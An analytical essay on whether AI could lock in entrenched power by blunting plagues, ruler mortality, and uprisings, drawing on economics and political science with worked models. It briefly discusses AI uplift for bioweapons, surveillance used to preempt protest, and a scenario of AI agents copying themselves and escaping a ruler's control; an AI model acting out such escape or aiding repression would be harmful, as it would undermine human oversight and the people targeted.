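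Access to AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But people with AI tended to get further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced a beginner's chances or more than doubled them. The trial also used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and it studied people with no training, who are not the most worrying users. AI developers have been more cautious than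 the trial alone would suggest. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have put extra biological safeguards on their most capable models because they could not rule out the models giving a novice meaningful help.

The danger falls only if defence improves more than attack. Suppose AI multiplied each attacker's chance of starting an epidemic by 1.42, the trial's central estimate for a single task. (The trial doesn't show this, since starting an epidemic takes much more than one task.) Medicine would then have to stop 30 per cent of those epidemics to keep the risk where it was. With a multiplier of 2.62, it would have to stop 62 per cent. If AI also encouraged more people to try, medicine would have to stop a larger share.

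AI seems more likely to end natural plague as a threat to entrenched orders than to end plague altogether, because an attacker who spreads disease deliberately can respond to the defences against it, whereas a natural plague doesn't.

### Why deaths raised wages

Even if a plague does come, it might not weaken the people in charge. The Black Death weakened landlords because it left them with as much land as before but far fewer people to work it. Rents fell, and labourers who disliked their pay could find a landlord more desperate for workers.

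That last step required him to be free to leave. In much of eastern Europe, landlords eventually tied peasants to the land, so the labour shortage did little to help them.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily employers can replace workers with equipment. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment for each worker, the elasticity is 2. The factor that becomes more plentiful takes a larger share of income if the elasticity is above 1, when capital and labour are called gross substitutes, and a smaller share if it is below 1, when they are called gross complements.

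A standard production function shows what this does to a plague. Output $Y$ depends on capital $K$ and labour $L$:

$$Y = \left[aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity. If employers compete for workers, the wage equals what one more worker would add to output, which is

$$w = (1-a)\left(\frac{Y}{L}\right)^{1/\sigma}.$$

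Start with one unit each of capital and labour and let $a$ be 0.4, so that 40 per cent of income goes to the owners of capital. Then let a plague kill half the workers and leave the capital alone. With an elasticity of 0.5, output falls from 1 to 0.625 and the wage rises from 0.6 to about 0.94. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes $Y = K^{0.4}L^{0.6}$.)

| Elasticity | Output | Wage | Owners' income | Labour's share, previously 60% |
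|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −38% | +56% | −61% | 75% |
| 1 | −34% | +32% | −34% | 60% |
| 2 | −32% | +17% | −18% | 51% |
| Perfect substitutes | −30% | 0% | 0% | 43% |

In the top row, the plague makes workers scarce, as it did in the fourteenth century, and the owners lose more than half their income. In the bottom row, machines can do anything a worker can, so employers can use them to replace the workers who died. The survivors earn the same as before and the owners lose nothing, so the plague does not reduce inequality even though it kills just as many people.

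### Wages after Covid-19

The United States had an unusual fall in wage inequality after the Covid-19 pandemic began. *The Unexpected Compression* (Autor, Dube and McGrew, 2023) compares the wages of workers near the top of the pay scale, who earned more than 90 per cent of workers, with those of workers near the bottom, who earned more than only 10 per cent. The ratio between them had risen by 28.6 log points over the four decades to 2019. (For small changes, a log point is about 1 per cent.) It then fell by 8.6 log points in about three and a half years, which undid almost a third of the rise. Hourly pay near the bottom rose by 7.8 per cent after inflation between January 2020 and June 2023. Average pay at every level had jumped in the spring of 2020, largely because many low-paid workers lost their jobs and dropped out of the figures. Over the next three years, pay near the bottom kept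 up with inflation, while real pay in the middle and near the top fell by about 6 and 8 percentage points.

Covid deaths were too few to explain the change. The disease killed roughly one American in 300, most of them past working age. Even if all of them had been workers, the production function above, with an elasticity of 0.5, would predict a wage rise of about 0.3 per cent. Autor and colleagues attribute the change to a tight labour market, in which employers had many jobs to fill as lockdowns ended. Their other possible explanations include mass lay-offs that broke people's ties to their old employers, and government payments that gave households enough savings to be choosy about jobs.

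Autor and colleagues estimate that pay rises for people who moved to a new employer account for all of the wage compression, and that it was stronger in states with tighter labour markets. Medieval labourers had the same advantage on a larger scale, after far more deaths. Workers would lack this advantage after a plague in an automated economy, because an employer who can lease a machine doesn't need to outbid anyone for a worker.

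Dube reports in *The Wage Compression that Persisted* that most of the compression had lasted to November 2025, though real pay near the bottom hardly grew that year. He expects the gains of low-paid workers to be the most vulnerable if unemployment rises. These findings cover only wages, so they don't show that the pandemic took wealth from the people who had the most.

### Whether capital will replace labour

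Today's economy is closer to the top of the table than the bottom. Trammell and Patel, who expect full automation to make inequality extreme, agree. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robustly, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. A third hammer is of little use to somebody with two hands. A great plague would therefore probably still help workers today. Trammell and Patel expect the elasticity to rise above 1 once robots can do the work of human hands.

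Albrecht finds this plausible, but he denies that it would take labour's share of income to zero. One way the share could reach zero is for capital and labour to become perfect substitutes. In a passage that *AI and the future of labor demand* (2026) quotes, he says a zero share would require that no dollar anybody spends reach a human worker at any point in the supply chain, including whoever cleans the factory.

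The other way is for capital to grow without limit, so that its income far exceeds wages even though wages stay above zero. Savers would have to keep finding investment worthwhile no matter how many machines already existed. If they want a real return of 3 per cent, and rapid progress makes AI hardware lose 30 per cent of its value each year, a machine must always earn at least 33 per cent of its price a year. Albrecht thinks returns could well fall below that level at some point. Capital's share of income might then stop rising at 70 or 80 per cent.

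For plague, stopping there would make less difference than it seems, because a plague could lose its power to level long before human work became worthless. If the elasticity is 2 and capital's share has reached 70 per cent, killing half the workforce would raise wages by 29 per cent and cost the owners 9 per cent of their income. If capital's share were 95 per cent, wages would rise by 39 per cent and the owners would lose only 1.5 per cent. The survivors would get a bigger raise than in the table's third row, because output would hardly fall while the number of workers halved.

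Obsolescence would also shorten any gain workers made. After a plague, owners with too many machines for the surviving workers could stop replacing them. If the machines lost 30 per cent of their value a year, half of the stock's value would be gone in about two years, and wages would lose much of their gain. Medieval landlords could not do this because land does not wear out, so the surplus of land lasted until the population grew back.

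Trammell has since questioned his own premise that machines will take over all work. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he considers goods that people value partly because a human provides them, such as concerts. He shows that even a mild taste for these could keep labour's share high. Suppose a person's satisfaction from machine-made goods $K$ and human services $L$ is

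$$u = 10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L}).$$

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services, but people tire of them. If $L$ stays at 1 and prices reflect how much people want one more unit of each good, human services account for 9 per cent of spending when $K$ is 1, 52 per cent when $K$ is 5, and 99 per cent when $K$ is 10.

Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall in the long run. People have limited time, so an evening spent at a concert can't be spent on something machines provide. Inventors also keep creating new products that people want. Although no other company can make Coca-Cola's original drink, its share of American soda sales has fallen from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today because rivals introduced so many other drinks. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1 per cent of American output, and only about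 half of that goes to wages. Trammell concludes that the preference for human work will probably slow the decline without reversing it.

His comparison with soda is suggestive, though people may care more about who sings to them than about who bottles their drink. If he is wrong and human services come to dominate spending, a plague could make the surviving performers very well paid. But it would also kill much of their audience, so their pay would depend on whether the people with most of the money, or their heirs, survived to spend it.

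Workers whom nobody needed might still be able to threaten a plague. Trammell and Patel suggest that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them. Their example is a disgruntled worker who demands a yearly payment from the rich in return for not releasing a virus. They hope that a much milder form of this power could preserve democracy after automation. But a virus would also kill the poor, who would probably be the last to get the vaccine, which makes it a flawed replacement for the bargaining power that scarcity once gave to survivors.

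## Longer lives for rulers and generations

Rulers and owners die even when there is no war or plague. Medicine has so far only delayed their deaths. AI might postpone a ruler's death by decades, or let a copy of his mind govern after him. How much that would matter depends partly on how much change rulers' deaths have brought in the past.

### What changes when a ruler dies

Islam Karimov ruled Uzbekistan from independence in 1991 until he died in September 2016, and power passed smoothly to his prime minister. This is the usual result, according to Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, by the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor. It covers all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The same regime (the group in power and its rules for governing) was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases, and five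 years later in 76 per cent. When autocrats left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, the figures were 43 and 32 per cent.

That comparison understates the danger that a ruler's death poses to his regime. Revolts often remove a leader by toppling his regime, so regimes survive other exits less often partly by definition. Autocrats who died in office had also ruled for 16 years on average, against seven for the rest, so their regimes were probably stronger to begin with. Following the same regimes over time gives a fairer picture. About 13 per cent had collapsed by the year after the death, and then about 3 per cent a year collapsed over the next four. A ruler's death seems to endanger his regime, but only briefly, and most regimes survive it.

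Even when a regime fell, a new autocracy usually replaced it. The percentages imply that this happened in seven of about ten collapses, and that the other three led to a democracy.

Frantz and Kendall-Taylor think regimes survive a ruler's death because the elite had already chosen to support him and could lose all their privileges in a fight over the succession. A strong party or army helps them agree on a successor. Highly personal dictatorships without either collapsed 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for other dictatorships. A ruler who seized power with AI instead of accomplices would have an extremely personal regime. He might have no generals or ministers with a stake in a smooth succession, so unless he had told his AI systems whom to obey next, his army could go to whoever got control of it first when he died.

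A regime can also survive while its policies change completely. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) tests whether leaders affect economic growth. Leaders often lose power because the economy is doing badly, so comparing growth under different leaders would confuse cause and effect. Jones and Olken therefore used 57 cases since 1945 in which a leader died of natural causes or in an accident, so that the timing had nothing to do with the economy. They compared growth before and after each death and checked whether the change was unusually large for that country.

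They found that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make an economy a third larger after 20 years. The effect appeared in autocracies, especially those without parties or legislatures to constrain the leader. They found no effect in democracies, but few democratic leaders die in office, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

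This fits Bryan Caplan's view, cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Stalin died in 1953, and within three years Nikita Khrushchev had denounced him. Mao died in 1976, and within a few years Deng Xiaoping was opening China to markets. The Communist Party kept power both times, so Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's measure would show no change of regime. Rulers' deaths have done fairly little to change which group holds power, but they have sometimes greatly changed that group's ideology.

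### How much longer dictators would rule if they did not age

Most leaders lose power before ageing can remove them. In Jones and Olken's full data, which include democracies, only 65 of 1,294 periods of leadership ended with the leader's natural death.

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has estimated what would happen if dictators stopped ageing. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, give his own account of the method. He took databases of political leaders and fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which in its simplest form treats the risk of losing power after $t$ years in office as

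$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta a}.$$

Here $h_0$ is a baseline risk that depends on how long the leader has ruled, $a$ is his age, and $\beta$ measures how strongly age raises the risk. Holding $a$ fixed gives the risk for a ruler who never gets older.

Sandberg found that such dictators would rule only four years longer on average than the current figure of about 12 years. New dictators have many enemies, so their risk of losing power starts high. It falls as they get rid of competitors, then slowly rises, partly because of age. Most eventually fall to members of their own circle, and ageing can contribute to that. Robert Mugabe was 93 when Zimbabwe's army removed him in 2017, during a struggle over who would succeed him.

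In 2023, *AGI and Lock-in* still described Sandberg's results as forthcoming. Until he publishes them, outsiders can't check how much the four-year figure depends on which leaders he included.

The benefit of not ageing would be much larger for a dictator whom AI had already protected from his rivals. Suppose, for simplicity, that each risk stays constant over time. An average rule of 12 years then means a 1 in 12 chance of losing power each year, and an average of 16 years without ageing means 1 in 16. Ageing accounts for the difference, which is 1 in 48. If AI, for example through loyal automated security forces, divides the risk from rivals by $k$, the average rule becomes

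$$T = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{16k} + \frac{1}{48}}$$

for a ruler who ages, and $16k$ years for one who does not.

| Risk from rivals | Average rule with ageing | Average rule without ageing | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 12 years | 16 years | 4 |
| Half | 19 years | 32 years | 13 |
| A tenth | 37 years | 160 years | 123 |
| A hundredth | 47 years | 1,600 years | 1,553 |

The figures for rulers who age overestimate how long they would stay in power, because the real risk of dying rises steeply in old age. Better protection from rivals could help an ageless ruler for centuries, but aging soon limits how much it helps a mortal one.

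Caplan thinks Stalin's hold on power was already very secure. He estimates an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still have been ruling in 2018 if his programme to make himself immortal had succeeded. That implies a risk of losing power of about 1 in 290 a year. At Sandberg's average of 1 in 16 a year, the chance that Stalin would still have been ruling in 2018 would be under 2 per cent.

Both could be right, since Stalin was not a typical dictator and had killed many of his possible rivals. Suppose that 20 dictators in every 1,000 were as secure as Caplan believes Stalin was. If none of the 1,000 aged, about 14 of those 20 would still be in power after a century, along with only one or two of the other 980. Lock-in depends on these few, and it is hard to estimate how many there would be from data on rulers who all aged.

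Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He finds that the rise is better explained by dictators living longer and getting better at keeping power than by their taking office later. Democracies avoid such a rise by replacing their leaders regularly. Sandberg likewise suggests term limits for a world of very long lives, perhaps with a maximum of a century in the same job. Such limits would work for professors and prime ministers, but dictators can usually abolish their own.

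Longer lives would also give rulers more to lose by retiring. A ruler who expects to live another ten years gives up at most ten years of power, but one who expects to live for centuries has a selfish reason to make his position permanent, even if he doesn't care about his legacy.

### What medicine would have to achieve

Technology billionaires and venture capitalists are investing heavily in longevity research. According to Generations, a publication of the American Society on Aging, this research is unlikely to produce treatments within the investors' lifetimes. Sandberg was more hopeful in 2018. He said interventions against ageing were starting to work very well in the laboratory, though he expected many to take a long while to reach patients.

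AI might find promising drugs much faster, but researchers would still have to test them on people. About 2 per cent of 70-year-olds in rich countries die each year, so a trial with 10,000 of them could detect a modest benefit, such as a one-quarter fall in deaths, within two or three years. Showing that people could live to 150 would take many decades, unless researchers learned to predict lifespan from early changes in the body. An elderly dictator might take the drugs before that evidence existed.

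Even if rulers stopped ageing, they would still die eventually, so an order that depended on one human ruler's survival would be far from permanent. If a drug kept a 70-year-old ruler's risk of dying at 2 per cent a year, he would live another 50 years on average. If it lowered his risk to that of a healthy 30-year-old, roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, he would live about another 1,000 years on average.

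Owners would also gain from longer lives. An estate tax of 40 per cent, paid once every 30 years, costs a family about 1.7 per cent of its wealth a year, and an owner who never died would never pay it. But if capital earned 20 per cent a year in an automated economy, large fortunes would outgrow the tax anyway.

### Copies of a ruler

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how a ruler could overcome the limits of a human body. He imagines that in the 1950s Stalin had uploaded his mind to a computer, or trained an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. Copies of him could then have filled the Politburo (the party's ruling committee), the police and the army. MacAskill argues that such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered.

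Nobody can do either of these things yet. Uploading would mean scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it. *AGI and Lock-in* calls it plausible that this will come soon after AGI. An imitation would need no scan. Engineers could already train a language model on a ruler's speeches and letters, and it might sound a lot like him. Building one that decided as he would have on questions he never faced would be much harder, and after his death nobody could check its decisions with him.

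Stalin wanted power for himself, so a perfect copy of him might not want to serve the original or the other copies. Filling the Politburo with copies seems unwise if most dictators fall to the people around them. AI systems that wanted the original Stalin to rule would be safer for him, but they would not be copies of him. MacAskill's example therefore works only if each copy cares more about Stalin's programme than about its own position.

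Regents have often ruled in the name of a child king, and engineers who could edit a dead dictator's copy might rule in his.

A ruler who lived for centuries could also change his mind, so his values might not last as long as he did. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to prevent this by altering themselves. A religious zealot might make himself permanently certain of his faith, or give himself a desire to obey his teacher and a desire never to lose that obedience. Others might do something similar because their community expected it. This should be easier for digital minds, whose beliefs are data that an engineer could in principle edit. Doing it in a living brain would require a far better understanding of how neurons produce beliefs than anyone has now.

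### When one generation replaces another

Longer lives could slow changes in values even where no single ruler matters. The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific ideas usually win because their opponents die, not because they change their minds. Sandberg says attempts to test this have had mixed results. Some scientific revolutions won over a field's existing scientists, while others do seem to have needed a new generation. He expects life extension to cause more trouble in universities than in dictatorships, because professors who kept getting better at academic politics could keep their posts forever.

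The effect of longer lives on a whole society depends on how often people change their minds. Suppose adult life lasts 60 years, so that one adult in 60 dies each year and a new adult takes their place. If 20 per cent of those who die hold some new view and 80 per cent of the newcomers do, support for it rises by one percentage point a year even if nobody ever changes their mind. If adult life lasted 180 years, support would rise by only a third of a point a year. But if persuasion added another point a year in both cases, the longer lifespan would reduce the total rise only from 2 points a year to 1.33.

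Persuasion can be fast. American support for same-sex marriage rose from about a quarter of adults in the mid-1990s to about 70 per cent in the early 2020s. On the assumptions above, only about 43 per cent of adults would have died and been replaced in that time. That turnover could explain nearly all of the rise only if almost everyone who died had opposed same-sex marriage and almost every newcomer supported it. Many people must therefore have changed their minds. Other beliefs may be harder to change, especially those that people's careers or status depend on.

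Sandberg also suggests comparing societies with older and younger populations, and he sees little sign that long lives have made northern Europe resistant to change. That is only mildly reassuring, since these countries differ from younger ones in many other ways and none has lifespans near 200 years. Longer lives would also give the young a smaller share of the vote. In a stable population, people who have been adults for less than 20 years make up a third of all adults if adult life lasts 60 years, but only a ninth if it lasts 180.

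### Choosing the values of successors

Parents and governments have always tried to pass on their values, with mixed success. Stalin's daughter defected to the United States in 1967. MacAskill argues that people could eventually make sure their successors agreed with them, because most new minds will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen. Later, parents might choose the preferences of their biological children too.

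Orders could then keep their values even if every ruler and citizen still died. This could happen without a dictator, because decent people might give every new mind the moral views of their own time, as their ancestors might have done with views that now seem appalling. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may need new minds that grow up without too much pressure to agree with the old ones, much as Planck thought science needed new scientists.

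People are closer to designing AI successors than human ones. AI companies already train their models to have certain preferences, though not yet reliably. Nobody knows how to give a child a particular political belief by altering its genes or brain. Today's AI systems don't vote or hold office, however, so AI systems with chosen values would replace a generation of decision-makers only if people gave them those roles.

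Competing companies would also probably give their AI systems different values, which would preserve some disagreement. A government that imposed one set of values on every system would remove that disagreement, even if most voters approved of the choice at the time.

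## Revolution, surveillance and automated security forces

A ruler who never aged could still lose power to his own people. For an uprising to succeed, discontented people must discover that others agree with them, and enough of them must join. Then either the security forces must refuse to crush them, or the elite must decide that concessions would harm it less than fighting on. AI could interfere at each point by helping the police find organisers before a crowd forms, replacing soldiers who might refuse to shoot, and keeping the economy running during a strike.

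### How a crowd forms

People who hate their government often wait for others to protest first, because the police can't arrest everybody in a big crowd. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a different threshold for rioting, from 0 to 99, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first person, and the riot would end with one rioter. A newspaper would call the first crowd radicals and the second solid citizens, although they differ only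 in one person's threshold.

The average level of anger is therefore a poor guide to whether people will revolt. If $F(x)$ is the share of people whose threshold is at most $x$, and a share $r_t$ has joined by time $t$, then

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t),$$

and the crowd stops growing once $r = F(r)$. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 per cent. If the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, only about 4 per cent of people ever join. If it is 13, nearly everybody does, because slightly more people are willing to go early.

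So the police can contain a riot without frightening the whole population. In Granovetter's square, arresting the person with a threshold of 30 would stop the riot at 30 people, and arresting the one with a threshold of 3 would stop it at three. Digital surveillance can help the police find such people in time. Waging Nonviolence (2022) describes governments using chat histories, location data, photos and friends lists, along with facial recognition and spyware, to punish dissidents before they mobilise.

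Real crowds are less fragile than this, though. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in thresholds. In the square where the riot stopped at one person, if each of the other 99 had a 1 per cent chance of joining on impulse, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them did, which would be enough to set off everyone else. But if the police had deterred everybody with a threshold between 1 and 10, ten people would have to join on impulse at the same moment, and the chance of that is less than one in ten million. Police could therefore achieve much more by deterring all the likely early joiners than by deterring one, which would probably make little difference.

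### Hidden discontent

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains why revolutions so often come as a surprise. People who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, so each of them underestimates how many others feel the same. An unimportant event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can bring more people into the open, and a government that seemed unshakeable may collapse. Kuran told the online magazine Persuasion that only weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience he would not live to see the great revolution.

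Intensive surveillance has not always solved this problem for rulers. East Germany had roughly one full-time secret police officer for every 180 citizens, plus a large network of informers, and its government still fell in 1989. The officers knew that many people complained, but they could not tell how many would march once it seemed safe.

AI could read far more private messages than any secret police force, and it might estimate people's thresholds for joining an uprising from them. A ruler with good estimates could arrest the people likely to join first. He could also use what he learned to remove a grievance cheaply, for example by repairing a city's water supply before anyone protested. Either would make an uprising less likely, and removing grievances would also leave people better off.

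The political scientist Eddie Yang has pointed out that heavier repression leaves such systems with worse training data. An AI model learns to recognise dissent from examples, but frightened people write down few of their real opinions, and censors delete many of those they find. The model is most likely to fail in a crisis, when people start complaining about new things in new words.

This is a weakness in a model trained on a country's own social media. But a government can also train models on text from freer countries, and people can't falsify their movements and calls nearly as easily as their posts. Yang's problem will probably make predictions less accurate but not useless.

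Even an accurate system would produce a lot of false alarms, because so few people organise uprisings. Suppose 5,000 people in a country of 50 million are potential organisers, and an AI system flags 99 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of everybody else. The police would have a list of about 505,000 names, of which fewer than one in a hundred would be correct. Arresting them all would give half a million people and their families a new reason to hate the government. The share of other people wrongly flagged would have to fall to 1 in 10,000 before about half the names on the list were correct. A government might instead arrest nobody and let people know that it was watching.

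### What surveillance has achieved so far

Some of the best evidence comes from China in the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. To help separate cause from effect, they looked at how weather affected protests. Weather that makes protests more likely had less effect in places that had already bought more of the technology.

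That is good evidence that surveillance can discourage local protests, but local protests are very different from revolutions. The evidence also can't show whether people had become less angry or had only learned to hide their anger. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and a few people called for Xi Jinping to resign. The police later traced many of the protesters through their phones, and the protests soon stopped. But surveillance had not prevented the crowds from forming, and the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions within weeks.

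Democracies own similar tools. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including a Chinese police data platform, Russia's Sfera, facial-recognition vans in Britain and number-plate readers in the United States. They found that the same features help governments to repress people in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected much more variation between the two. These features included central databases that the police can search, gaps in the law, and staff who ignore the rules meant to keep a human in charge. An elected leader who wanted to stay in power illegally might therefore inherit much of what he needed. The comparison is qualitative and relies on public information about secretive systems, so it can't be used to estimate how many protests these systems have prevented.

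### Why fewer uprisings succeed

Uprisings have been failing more often. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counts 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence. Among those that had ended, about 51 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns and about 26 per cent of the violent ones succeeded within a year of their peak. But after 2010, less than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, down from 65 per cent in the 1990s, and only 8 per cent of violent ones did.

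In their 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Maria Stephan argued that nonviolent campaigns do much better than violent ones. Crabtree and Holbein re-examined the book in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026) and found no clear basis in the cross-country data for such a large advantage. Their criticism concerns the choice between methods, so it does not directly challenge the decline over time. Mass movements that demand democracy, a narrower group, have done even worse. Governments have defeated about 90 per cent of them since 2010, according to Chenoweth's Nonviolent Action Lab.

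Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements themselves rather than better surveillance. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 per cent after 2010. Organisers now rely on marches, which they can arrange online in days, and neglect strikes, which take longer to prepare but do more damage. More than half of nonviolent movements in the 2010s had a violent fringe, up from about a third in earlier decades. Violence frightens off supporters and gives the government an excuse for a crackdown, so the police sometimes infiltrate movements to provoke violence.

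The timing supports Chenoweth, since success rates were already falling before most governments had much AI. But the two explanations overlap. Organising online makes a movement easier to watch, and crowds may be smaller partly because surveillance deters people who would have joined early. Chenoweth also warns against concluding that today's surviving regimes are unusually strong. Observers thought Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan was immovable until protesters toppled it in 2019, and then decided it had been weak all along.

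How often governments fall also depends on how many uprisings begin. At least 96 nonviolent campaigns started in the 2010s, compared with 60 in the previous decade. At a success rate slightly above 40 per cent, the lowest consistent with Chenoweth's account, the earlier campaigns would have defeated about 25 governments or occupiers. At just under 34 per cent, the later ones would have defeated about 32. Some of the later campaigns had not finished, so the comparison is rough, but rulers as a group may have been no safer in the 2010s than in the decade before.

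### When soldiers refuse

Large crowds rarely defeat an army in a fight. Chenoweth told the Belfer Center that numbers matter because they can change the loyalties of the people a regime depends on. In the most dramatic cases, soldiers, police or officials defect by refusing orders or switching sides. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators trying to remove Slobodan Milošević.

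A soldier is more likely to hesitate to shoot if he might hit somebody he knows. If he has 20 close friends and relatives who are as likely to protest as anyone else, the chance that at least one of them is on the streets is 42 per cent when 2.7 per cent of the population is protesting, and 23 per cent when 1.3 per cent is. The smaller crowds of recent years may therefore also have made defection less likely. Early arrests can have the same effect by preventing crowds from forming, so that soldiers don't have to decide whether to shoot.

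Thaler (2026) writes in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment* that governments have a greater capacity for surveillance and repression than at almost any time in history. Yet protesters have kept toppling them. In August 2024, Bangladesh's army decided not to fire on crowds to enforce a curfew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country. In September 2025, Nepal's prime minister resigned a day after police killed at least 19 people at protests that began when his government blocked most social media. A month later, soldiers from an elite unit in Madagascar urged others to refuse orders to shoot, then joined the protesters. The president fled, and a colonel from the unit took power rather than the protesters.

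Other governments survived because their forces obeyed. Venezuelan forces arrested about 2,000 people after the disputed election of July 2024, and Tanzanian forces shot many protesters after the election of October 2025. None of these governments, including those that fell, had machines that could have replaced its soldiers. The successful uprisings changed who governed, but none seized property on anything like the scale of the communist revolutions, and most owners kept what they had.

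Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't do too much harm to the people its soldiers come from, and that soldiers and police can refuse a particular order, individually or as a unit. Machines that always obeyed would remove both restraints. Citizens might welcome these machines at first, because they could also reduce crime and petty corruption.

A ruler could benefit from automating only part of his army. Soldiers who are thinking of refusing orders watch what their comrades do, much as protesters watch each other, and a few armed machines behind them could make it far more dangerous to refuse first. But people would still have to repair, arm and direct the machines, and they could refuse instead. There would be far fewer of them, so the ruler could pay them better and watch them more closely, but each refusal would matter more, since an operator who directs 500 drones could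 ground them all by refusing.

Engineers could also preserve the restraint by training security robots to refuse orders to shoot unarmed people. A democracy might require this by law. A dictator would not, but if he imported his robots, he might have to accept the supplier's terms or worry that the supplier could switch them off. Foreign aid may already have constrained some rulers in a somewhat similar way. Chenoweth cites Daniel Ritter's argument that rulers who depend on democratic allies must at least appear to respect human rights, as in Egypt in 2011, when the army relied on foreign assistance and was sensitive to outside scrutiny. But Chenoweth thinks foreign governments have usually mattered much less than mass participation and defections at home.

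Some writers expect AI to make dictators less secure. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, notes that authoritarian states control people through punishment and loyalty to the nation or the party. Nobody can jail an AI agent or make it feel loyal, and it could copy itself or move abroad. Automation would also leave more citizens redundant and resentful.

Punishment and loyalty are ways of controlling people, though, and a ruler wouldn't need them to control aligned AI. Veitch's argument therefore depends on alignment failing, and he offers no data showing that it will. If it did fail, a dictator who had given his army to AI might lose control of it, but there is no reason to think his people would benefit. The resentful citizens make uprisings more likely to start, but not more likely to succeed against forces that obey the ruler.

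### Strikes, repression and concessions

Workers can put pressure on a government without winning over its soldiers. In South Africa, strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions led many white business owners to voice support for the movement against apartheid. In February 2020, Hong Kong hospital workers went on strike to demand that the government close its border with mainland China, and the government shut all but three checkpoints. Chenoweth considers general strikes much more disruptive than marches and more likely to win quick concessions.

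Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose this leverage once AI can do their members' jobs, but the loss might be uneven. If machines did 90 per cent of the work but still needed people for the other 10 per cent, those people could stop all of it, though there would be few enough of them for the government to buy off.

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites facing a threat of revolution compare what they would lose by repressing it with what they would lose by redistributing money or power. Greater inequality can make repression more attractive, because the poor majority in a democracy would vote to tax the rich more heavily. Trammell and Patel summarise the historical argument that industrialisation spread democracy by giving economic power to many workers who could easily organise.

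Automation affects both sides of that comparison. In a simple version, repression costs the elite

$$C = g + \ell + qR,$$

where $g$ is what they spend on security forces, $\ell$ is the income they lose to strikes, $R$ is their total income and $q$ is the chance that the uprising succeeds anyway and takes everything. They repress if $C$ is less than the cost of the concessions that would satisfy the crowd. The numbers below are invented, and assume that total output is 100 and that concessions cost 10.

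| | Human workers and soldiers | Automated economy, human soldiers | Automated economy and forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite's income | 40 | 95 | 95 |
| Cost of security forces | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Income lost to strikes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that the uprising succeeds | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| Total cost of repression | 16 | 22 | 4 |
| Cheaper choice | Concede | Concede | Repress |

In the middle column, workers have lost the power to strike, but repression has become riskier for the elite because they have much more to lose if their soldiers defect. The order in which AI replaces workers and soldiers could therefore matter a great deal. People who had lost their jobs to AI might still win generous concessions, provided the army was still human.

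Growth could also make concession the better choice for the elite. If the fully automated economy were ten times as large, the elite would have an income of 950, and a 1 per cent chance of losing it would mean an expected loss of 9.5. Repression would then cost 12.5, more than the 10 given up by conceding, even with an obedient robot army. This holds only if the crowd asks for no more than before and the elite cannot push the risk much below 1 per cent.

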